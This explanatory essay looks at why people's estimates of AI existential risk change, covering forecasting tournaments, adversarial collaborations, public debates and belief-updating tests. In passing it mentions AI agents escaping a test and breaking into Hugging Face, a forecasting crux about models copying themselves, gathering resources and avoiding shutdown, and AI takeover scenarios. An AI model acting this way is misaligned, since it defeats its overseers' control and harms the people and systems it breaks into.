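The optimists cite arguments about alignment more often than the people who became alarmed, most of whom were reacting to how fast AI was improving. Yudkowsky is an exception, since he became worried through an argument about goals. Another is *My AI vibes are shifting*, which reports a drop in estimated risk from about 5% to 1% and mentions the enormous cost of AI infrastructure, which bears on the timeline. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* describes losing faith in the usual story of doom after finally reading *Superintelligence* and finding the case less convincing than expected.

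Most of the worried changed their minds about the timeline claim, while most of the calmer people changed theirs about the danger claim, so both groups could be right. Someone who learned from both might still end up with the same p(doom). As with Ruth and Omar, a higher chance that the AI arrives can offset a lower chance that it causes a catastrophe.

The optimists are no more independent of one another than the worried are. Turner worked with Pope on a theory of how values form in brains and neural networks, and a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay on counting inspired Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. Belrose and Garriga-Alonso had both worked at FAR.AI.

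Surprise also mattered to the two clearest converts, Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso, who had not expected the models to behave so well. This makes their optimism easier to overturn than Turner's, which rests on an objection to counting possible goals. If later models behave badly even after careful alignment training, Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso will lose much of their reason for being calm, but Turner's objection will be unaffected.

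## What happens when opposed groups examine AI risk together?

Few of the people who changed their minds about AI risk had written down a probability beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected better records by asking people who disagreed to work on the question together and comparing their estimates before and after.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions over four stages. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the stages to reward both accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to try to persuade one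 another.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, reports that AI experts and superforecasters discussed AI risk for four months without either group materially changing the other's views. At the end, the median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%, so the experts' estimate for extinction was about eight times as high.

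*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes several critics who thought the tournament had not given persuasion a fair chance. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird thought discussion declined as the tournament went on. The institute designed its next study partly to find out whether these critics were right.

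### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The new study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree beforehand on how to explore their disagreement. It ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky ran, paid for the study, and its staff recommended many of them.

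This recruitment made persuasion harder. Anyone who had been persuaded during the tournament to give an estimate above 1% could not join the sceptics, so the study tested arguments on people who had resisted similar ones the year before.

The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most attended question sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with somebody from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

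Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this narrowly, as extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below a million or the world economy stays tiny for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live permanently under machine control would not count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Bayes factor implied by the medians | Mean before | Mean after | Individual changes |
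|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 | 0.54% | 0.46% | 5 up, 4 down, 1 corrected a typing error |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0.75 | 28.4% | 23.8% | 6 down, none up |

The median sceptic's odds rose by a factor of 1.2, but reaching the concerned group's 20% would have taken a factor of about 250. An outsider who started at 5% and treated the two groups' shifts as independent evidence would end at about 4.5%. The sceptics' mean fell while their median rose, so it isn't clear which way they moved as a group.

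The discussion seems to have caused only part of these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who became less worried, three said policymakers or the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected, which was part of the reason one of them went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. The fifth had moved some probability to an AI takeover that did not meet the study's definition of existential catastrophe, and so may have been no less worried about losing control. The sixth gave no reason.

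Hinton left Google and began warning the public while the project was under way. The three participants' explanation suggests that such warnings can either raise or lower a worried person's estimate of the risk. A famous convert is some evidence that the danger is real, but also a reason to expect governments to act, which lowers the risk.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the project's article in the journal Risk Analysis, describes the project in its subtitle as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

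### Why the gap stayed open

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: that the two sides had not understood each other, that they expected different developments by 2030, that they expected different developments after 2030, and that they differed about something more general than AI.

#### Misunderstanding

They found moderate evidence against the first explanation. At the end of the project, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics described the other side's arguments nearly as well.

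The sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments left out the claim that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed. The omission matters because each side said the other's scenario required a long chain of unlikely steps. Three of the 11 concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on the project thought the other side was misreading them. People may be able to list an opponent's arguments without understanding why the opponent finds them convincing.

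#### Different expectations for 2030

The participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes and made forecasts on 33 of the most promising. The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

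The study measured this crux using one pair, a sceptic it called Blake and a concerned participant it called Yael. Blake started at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators do find these abilities, Blake would rise only to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they don't, Blake would barely change and Yael would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. A compromise between their forecasts gives evaluators a 22% chance of finding the abilities. At those odds, the gap should shrink on average by about one point, or roughly 5%.

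Blake and Yael expect to agree only slightly more, because the dangerous abilities probably won't appear, which would reassure Yael. The median sceptic was more responsive than Blake and would go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Anyone at 0.1% can consistently give at most a one in ten chance of rising to 1%, so they have to expect small changes.

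The sceptics generally wanted to see dangerous behaviour before worrying about it. OpenAI's agents behaved dangerously in 2026, when they escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. But the break-in alone would not settle the METR question, which is about AI copying itself, gathering resources and evading shutdown.

Many popular topics were poor cruxes. The median person on either side would not change their estimate if AI raised American growth to 4% a year, or if the government required companies to test models before release. Other questions mattered to only one side. If careful thinkers came to agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 2%, but the median sceptic's would not change. Both groups gave such agreement a 5% chance.

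#### Different expectations for later centuries

The two groups agreed closely on one question about AI timelines. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. One sceptic said that his view of the danger would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

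Their estimates were much closer for a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period, including extinction, misaligned AI killing half of humanity, and AI making people's lives miserable on average. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The concerned group's odds were about 1.6 times as high as the sceptics', compared with about 200 times for existential catastrophe by 2100.

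The two groups agreed on the total risk over a thousand years, but the concerned group expected most of it before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The study also doesn't show that discussion produced this agreement, since the participants may have held these views all along. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, so nobody knows how well they or anyone else can forecast over a thousand.

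Some sceptics nevertheless accepted much of the policy claim. One called a 1% risk high. Another said that policy should be the same whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity, because both chances were far too high.

#### Different habits of thought

Both groups reasoned from precedent, but they chose different ones. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected humanity to do badly once something much more capable exists.

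The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader of the institute's summary thought this might not be a general habit of theirs, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while someone who expects no break can just point to the historical record.

### Each side would listen to its own converts

The best crux for the concerned group was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, including Christiano, would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimated probability of existential catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, a Bayes factor of about 0.19, while the median sceptic's would not change. This question would therefore widen the disagreement more than any other in the study. Christiano's warning in September 2026 does not seem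 to be a step towards halving his estimate.

The sceptics' best crux was whether, by 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%, ten times the starting estimate. The result would also matter to some of the concerned participants, who were more willing to learn from superforecasters than the sceptics were to learn from alignment researchers.

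These answers support the view that people treat changes of mind as evidence, but count against the idea that an opponent's change of mind is the most persuasive. Participants expected to learn most from people who shared their outlook, which is broadly consistent with Calvert's model of biased advice. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a trusted peer who changes their mind has probably learned something surprising, though they can't rule out simple deference.

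This adds to the double-counting problem for an outsider, since some superforecasters might become worried only because a few of their peers already had.

### Must an argument that fails to move good forecasters be weak?

One reader of the institute's summary argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so an argument needs to be very good to overcome that record. If smart people with a good predictive record study it for weeks and hardly change their minds, he wrote, it almost certainly isn't good enough. He thought safety researchers had more reason to be biased than the superforecasters, because if the researchers are right they may be among the most important people in history, while the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. He said he would have thought quite differently if they had gone up to even 1% or 2%.

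His inference depends on how often a sound argument would persuade such people. If a sound argument would visibly move the sceptics three times in five and an unsound one only once in ten, their failure to move has a Bayes factor of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. Someone who gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound should then lower that to 31%. If the rates were instead one in five and one in twenty, the factor would be 0.8/0.95, or 0.84, and the 50% would drop only to 46%.

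The second pair of numbers seems more accurate for these sceptics. They had told the researchers that they distrusted long theoretical arguments, so most would probably have kept their views whether this argument was good or bad. The institute had also chosen them for their low estimates after the tournament.

A similar inference would count against the sceptics, whose arguments also had little effect on well-informed people. Five of the 11 concerned participants did not change their estimates, and at least three of the others changed theirs because of politics. The reader's point about bias is a reason to give the sceptics' failure to persuade less weight, but not to ignore it.

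### How the tournament's AI predictions turned out

The inference also assumes that these people were good forecasters of AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by then. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI later achieved. Three are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025.

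| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each ratio is a Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. The four results are not independent, because general improvements in language models contributed to all of them. The combined factor should therefore be much smaller than the product of the four, which is about 65, and perhaps not far above the individual factors.

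The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Perhaps the experts expected faster technological change in general than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen.

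Overall accuracy also isn't a good test of the sceptics' main assumption. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, so a rule that predicts no change scored better than the typical individual forecaster. The same rule would have failed badly on the AI questions. Forecasters who expect little change can therefore score well on most subjects and still be misled about AI.

Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so it doesn't show that the concerned were right about the danger. Predicting test scores also requires different knowledge from predicting what goals a very capable system would pursue. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic expected slightly better AI coding by 2030 than the median concerned participant did, and gave a 20% chance, compared with 10%, that AI would solve novel mathematical problems.

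The check weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. It doesn't affect their argument that killing every human is difficult. People who underestimated three years of progress may also be underestimating the next 75. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

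### Do scientists concede in adversarial collaborations?

Researchers in other fields have run adversarial collaborations on questions that experiments can test. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 participants in such projects, nearly all in psychology or economics, and 29 scholars from 13 projects replied. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

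Some of the complicated answers described real progress. One scholar had learned when his own theory held and when his opponent's did. But nobody said the results favoured the other side more than their own, and five people complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. A neutral arbiter who had overseen several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but didn't think the results justified it, because both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand.

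The 29 are not representative. All had finished, or nearly finished, their projects, and nobody who had abandoned one replied, so people who quarrelled or saw their theory fail may be missing. Isch and colleagues also relied on what people remembered about their beliefs, whereas the institute's forecasters had recorded theirs in advance. Tetlock co-wrote the institute's two studies and supports the method, but these results suggest it does little to change people's minds.

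If scientists seldom concede even when they can run an experiment, the small changes in the 2023 study are less surprising. They may reflect how people usually behave in a direct contest with opponents, in which case they are weak evidence about the arguments for AI risk. Yudkowsky and Bengio changed their minds over months or years, and neither had an opponent waiting for him to concede.

### The joint text of November 2025

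Two widely read works published in April 2025 came to represent opposite expectations about AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

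That July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who also attended, drafted a statement of what the two sides had in common. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied, and the magazine Asterisk published the result in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

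The text uses "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both sides accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It will be a normal technology that spreads fairly gradually | How soon this stage will end |
| Strong AGI within ten years | The world would not be normal at all | Whether it is likely, or would need slow learning in the real world |
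| Benchmarks | AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing ones | How much this shows about doing real jobs |
| Alignment | Unsolved; people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
| AI that improves AI | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automated research would lead to superintelligence |

They also agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons or other critical systems, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, and that whistleblowers should have better protection. The two sides thus accepted a mild version of the policy claim but disagreed widely about the timeline claim. On the danger claim, both expected AI to remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss. Kapoor and Narayanan thought other safeguards would help manage the consequences, while the *AI 2027* authors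 expected such safeguards to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

Some of this agreement is conditional. Both sides accept that strong AGI within ten years would be momentous, but a person can accept that while thinking it will almost certainly not happen. The condition still has some value because it lets Narayanan and Kapoor say in advance what would count against them. Kapoor and colleagues say that strong AGI on that schedule would mean the normal-technology view had failed or stopped being useful.

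The serious disputes remained. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, rejects six claims in the other side's essay, including the claim that the speed of AI progress is strictly limited. A guide in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two positions.

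Between April and November, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI went from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. All three had moved towards their opponents on the timeline claim, but they attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and did not credit Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no comparable dates, but they expected humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

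The workshop seems mainly to have changed what each side believed about the other. Like the forecasters of 2023, the participants found that events in the next few years would provide little evidence about who was right. If both sides expect AI to beat experts on most benchmarks and still make mistakes when booking a flight, neither has to change its mind when that happens. The authors said they were working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives.

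## Do changes of mind follow the strength of the arguments?

The sceptics in the 2023 study spent eight weeks on the arguments for AI risk and barely changed their estimates. The arguments may be weak, or the sceptics may have resisted good ones. To tell which, someone would need to measure an argument's strength without relying on whether it persuades people. It would be circular to call an argument strong because it convinced Bengio, and then to say he was right to be convinced because the argument is strong.

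Some fields have such a measure. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. In a laboratory, an experimenter can put 70 red balls and 30 blue ones in one jar, and 30 red and 70 blue in another, then draw a ball from a jar picked at random. A red ball has a Bayes factor of 70/30, or about 2.3, in favour of the first jar, and the experimenter can compare that with how far people change their minds. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people usually change their minds too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence. If people make the same error about AI risk, the Bayes factors that an outsider infers from their before-and-after figures will be too large for weak evidence and too small for strong evidence.

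We can rarely measure the strength of conceptual arguments about AI independently. Critics can check the logic, but the flaw may be elsewhere. Turner's theorems about power-seeking, for example, can be valid and still not describe the systems that companies train. The most direct test of whether advanced AI is dangerous would be to build an AI far more capable than humans and see what it does, which is what the worried side wants to prevent. Expert ratings don't help much either, since experts may call an argument strong simply because it persuaded them.

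The best substitute is probably how well an argument has predicted the behavior of less capable systems. The Hugging Face break-in gave some support of this kind to Hubinger's worry about training on results, but the two sides had not agreed beforehand how much such an incident should count.

### The Harvard audience

At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches in the physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections in advance, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

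Respondents chose among seven ranges for the probability of existential risk from AI if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Most (61%) gave the same answer both times, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, which implies a Bayes factor of about 1.3. The median overstates the change. It rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if each range counts as its midpoint, which implies a Bayes factor of 2.3.

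| Familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Either a good argument or a bad one that sounds convincing would produce this pattern. Newcomers were hearing the argument for the first time, while the experts would already have taken it into account if it was good and would know the replies if it was bad. The two experts who moved down are too few to show anything about experts in general.

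The audience's estimates before the talk are slightly more informative. If the argument remains persuasive once people know it well, those familiar with it should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference. The argument's effect may wear off as people hear objections, or newcomers who choose to attend a talk on human extinction may be unusually worried to begin with.

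The study also reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. The ratio compares how probable that split would be if upward moves were more common, at the rate the study observed, with how probable it would be if both directions were equally likely. It is strong evidence that the audience moved towards Soares's view. It is not a Bayes factor in favour of AI risk, because the same split would give the same ratio even if his view were false.

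The shift in opinion may itself be exaggerated. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, although the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second, the 89 who answered both overrepresent those who were persuaded. The 89 were certainly not typical of the public, since 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

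Soares and Kestin wrote the study, so the speaker helped measure his own success. They discuss self-selection and social pressure, but their design has no comparison group. A better study would have a similar audience hear an equally skilled speaker for the other side, and would survey everyone again some months later. If the second speaker moved newcomers just as far in the opposite direction, the shifts would be better evidence about the effects of public speaking than about AI.

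### Does knowledge lead to concern?

At Harvard, familiarity had no clear connection with concern before the talk, but one appeared afterwards because the talk made newcomers more worried. Among the 111 experts in Field's survey, people who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Only 21% knew well or fairly well the concept of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The more familiar people were with it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

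The differences on some other questions were larger. Field asked people whether they were familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among those who were, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who weren't.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But concern may instead lead people to acquire the knowledge. Someone who already finds AI frightening is more likely to read about safety, look for work in the field and pick up its vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey, and people who apply for a safety fellowship are presumably already worried.

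A handful of such people could account for much of the difference. About 26 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, and about four of them agreed that we can always turn AI off. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers and none of them agreed, then four of the other 16, or 25%, did. The gap between those 16 and the unfamiliar respondents would be 16 percentage points, down from 26 for the whole group.

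Field also found that the most concerned people were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that concern comes from not knowing how machine learning works, but neither correlation shows whether people's familiarity or their level of concern came first.

The survey included an experiment that could have separated cause from effect. Participants rated nine statements, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages, including one by Russell, warned about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show that the readings were responsible. Only 87 people got beyond this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest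 effect.

Reading for a few minutes is also very different from studying for years. But Bengio read Russell's book-length argument in 2019 without changing his mind. If knowing the arguments does make people concerned, it seems to do so slowly or only when events reinforce the arguments.

### What machine-learning researchers liked in 2022

In an older study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns had about 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences read or watch the same eight introductions to AI safety and say what they thought of the arguments. The researchers preferred posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who works on machine learning himself. They liked a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith least, although people already concerned about AI tended to admire it. They commonly complained that the materials were too philosophical,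 too speculative or too focused on fears, and they wanted empirical evidence.

These ratings are a poor guide to which arguments were strong. The researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each text and how informative it was, but not how much it changed their minds. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. Carlsmith's talk was about existential risk from power-seeking AI, so people who rejected that conclusion had more to disagree with. The researchers could also see the authors' names, and another commenter proposed swapping the names to find out how much of the preference was respect for well-known researchers.

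Someone else objected that the study assumed the arguments were correct and examined only their presentation. If so, it could reveal better ways to persuade researchers, but not that they were right to be unpersuaded. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers who wanted empirical evidence in 2022 can now consider real incidents with AI agents.

### Premises about design and emergence

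Opponents may also fail to persuade each other because they start from different premises. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for those premises in interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers. The current version covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

They used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its premises. The models then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different guest, looked for incompatible premises, and identified which of these were roots. A root is a disagreement that would make others disappear if the two sides settled it.

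Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the root disagreements but only about 29% of all premises. Forecasts made up 26% of the roots and 11% of premises. Claims about present or past facts were the most common kind of premise, at 39%, but made up only 19% of the roots. Claims about values also made up a smaller share of the roots than of the premises.

The models traced the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether past success with countermeasures is evidence about risks that allow no second chance. Four further disagreements followed from their disagreement on the first. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable.

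Truong and colleagues summarise the existential-risk debate as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control. Pessimists expect capable systems to develop abilities and failures that nobody foresaw. LeCun's point that AI has no evolved drive to dominate fits the design view.

The study has some obvious weaknesses. Language models did most of the interpreting, and they filled in unstated premises by assuming that each guest was coherent. The guests are also not a representative sample of experts. The analysis does agree with the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which attributed disagreement more to different expectations and habits of thought than to misunderstanding. But the analysis shows only where the guests disagree, not which premises are true.

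Most of the people who became alarmed changed their forecasts, not their premises about design. Yudkowsky is the clear exception and Bengio a partial one. Hofstadter changed a premise about emergence, but that premise concerned what networks can do. Someone can accept that networks have surprising abilities and still believe that engineers will keep those abilities under control.

Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso are better examples on the other side. Both became more confident that developers can make AI systems behave roughly as intended, which is close to the optimists' premise about design.

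### Messages from converts

Public campaigns often use converts because audiences seem to trust them. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Conversion messages and attitude change*, using clips of a talk by Mark Lynas. Lynas is a British environmentalist who once helped destroy genetically modified crops and later defended them. Some participants watched him explain the crops' benefits. Others watched him say he had changed his mind, with or without a fuller account of why. Both conversion messages improved attitudes towards the crops more than plain advocacy did.

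The clips in which Lynas described his change of mind worked mainly by making his argument seem stronger, not by making him seem more credible. This is a little surprising, since converts are usually thought to be persuasive because admitting a mistake is hard and therefore suggests sincerity. Converts may instead be persuasive because they once shared their listeners' objections and know how to answer them. However, the clips differed in content, so we can't tell from the experiment whether his story improved the argument or only made the same argument sound better.

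In *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978), everyone read the same arguments in a political candidate's speech in favour of protecting the environment from a polluting company. Information about the candidate's background or audience led some readers to expect this position and others to expect the opposite. Those who had expected the opposite were more persuaded and thought the candidate less biased.

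When readers can't check the facts a speaker reports, it is sensible for them to trust the report more if it goes against the speaker's apparent interest, as Calvert's model suggests. But when the whole argument is on the page, the speaker's background doesn't make it any more valid. The experiment shows that an argument's persuasiveness can change while its quality stays the same.

Neither experiment tested whether the speaker was right. Someone who had turned against genetically modified crops after defending them might have been just as persuasive. The same applies to AI risk, where each side can point to someone who used to be on the other.

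### Do beliefs move more than they should?

We can check whether someone's changes of mind look like learning even without a measure of argument quality. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its next change of belief from what it already knows, because it should already have made that change. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this property to build a test that needs only the person's successive probabilities. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the same property to assess AI agents.

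Augenblick and Rabin use two quantities:

movement = the sum of (new probability − old probability)²

uncertainty = probability × (1 − probability)

For a rational person, the expected movement in beliefs over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. So rational people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be becoming more certain.

Someone about to watch two tosses of a fair coin gives two heads a 25% chance, so their initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, their estimate drops to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it is heads, their estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, equal to their initial uncertainty.

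Now suppose a commentator publishes a p(doom) every year.

| Year | p(doom) | Movement since the year before | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20% | | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 2023 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 2024 | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2025 | 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 2026 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The total movement is 0.22, but the commentator's uncertainty is the same in 2026 as in 2021. This is consistent with someone who reacts to every headline and learns nothing, but also with a rational person who receives strong evidence in one direction and then equally strong evidence in the other. The rule is only about averages, and in the coin example half of all rational observers move well over the average amount.

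Augenblick and Rabin's formula gives a limit for a single record. A rational person who starts at 20% with a sound prior has at most a 5% chance of moving by more than about 2.2 in total. This commentator would take about 50 years to move that much at the same pace. The formula is deliberately cautious, so the true limit is probably lower, but five annual changes are still far too few to reach it.

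A record of estimates that barely change is even harder to fault. Someone who fears a disaster may happen in any given year, and sees none, should lower their estimate in small steps, so it will move very little. LeCun's estimate has stayed near zero, but that doesn't prove he ignored the evidence.

Careless reporting can also look like irrational movement. If random errors in the commentator's published figures have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, they add about 0.02 to the excess movement each year, or 0.1 over the five changes in the table, which is nearly half of the 0.22. Answering a slightly different question each time, as Hinton often has, creates a similar problem.

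Averaging over many people makes the test much more powerful. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over 3,000 forecasters who answered questions about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters whose beliefs moved unusually far on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests that overreaction is partly a personal trait.

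A similar study of p(doom) would need regular estimates from many people, chosen without regard to whether they had changed their minds. Famous converts would be the wrong sample because they are known for having changed theirs. Likewise, if someone studied only the observers whose first toss was heads, their beliefs would appear to move 67% too much, even though they all reasoned perfectly.

Passing the test would not show that people were right either, because the test measures only how their beliefs change. Someone who updates consistently on a misleading source can pass.

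### Predictable changes of mind

The same principle implies that people who expect to be worried when they can see advanced AI up close should worry accordingly now. Carlsmith, whose talk the researchers liked least in 2022, makes this argument in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that people often become much more worried about AI risk after trying a new model such as GPT-4. That makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon, but if they had, they should have been worried already.

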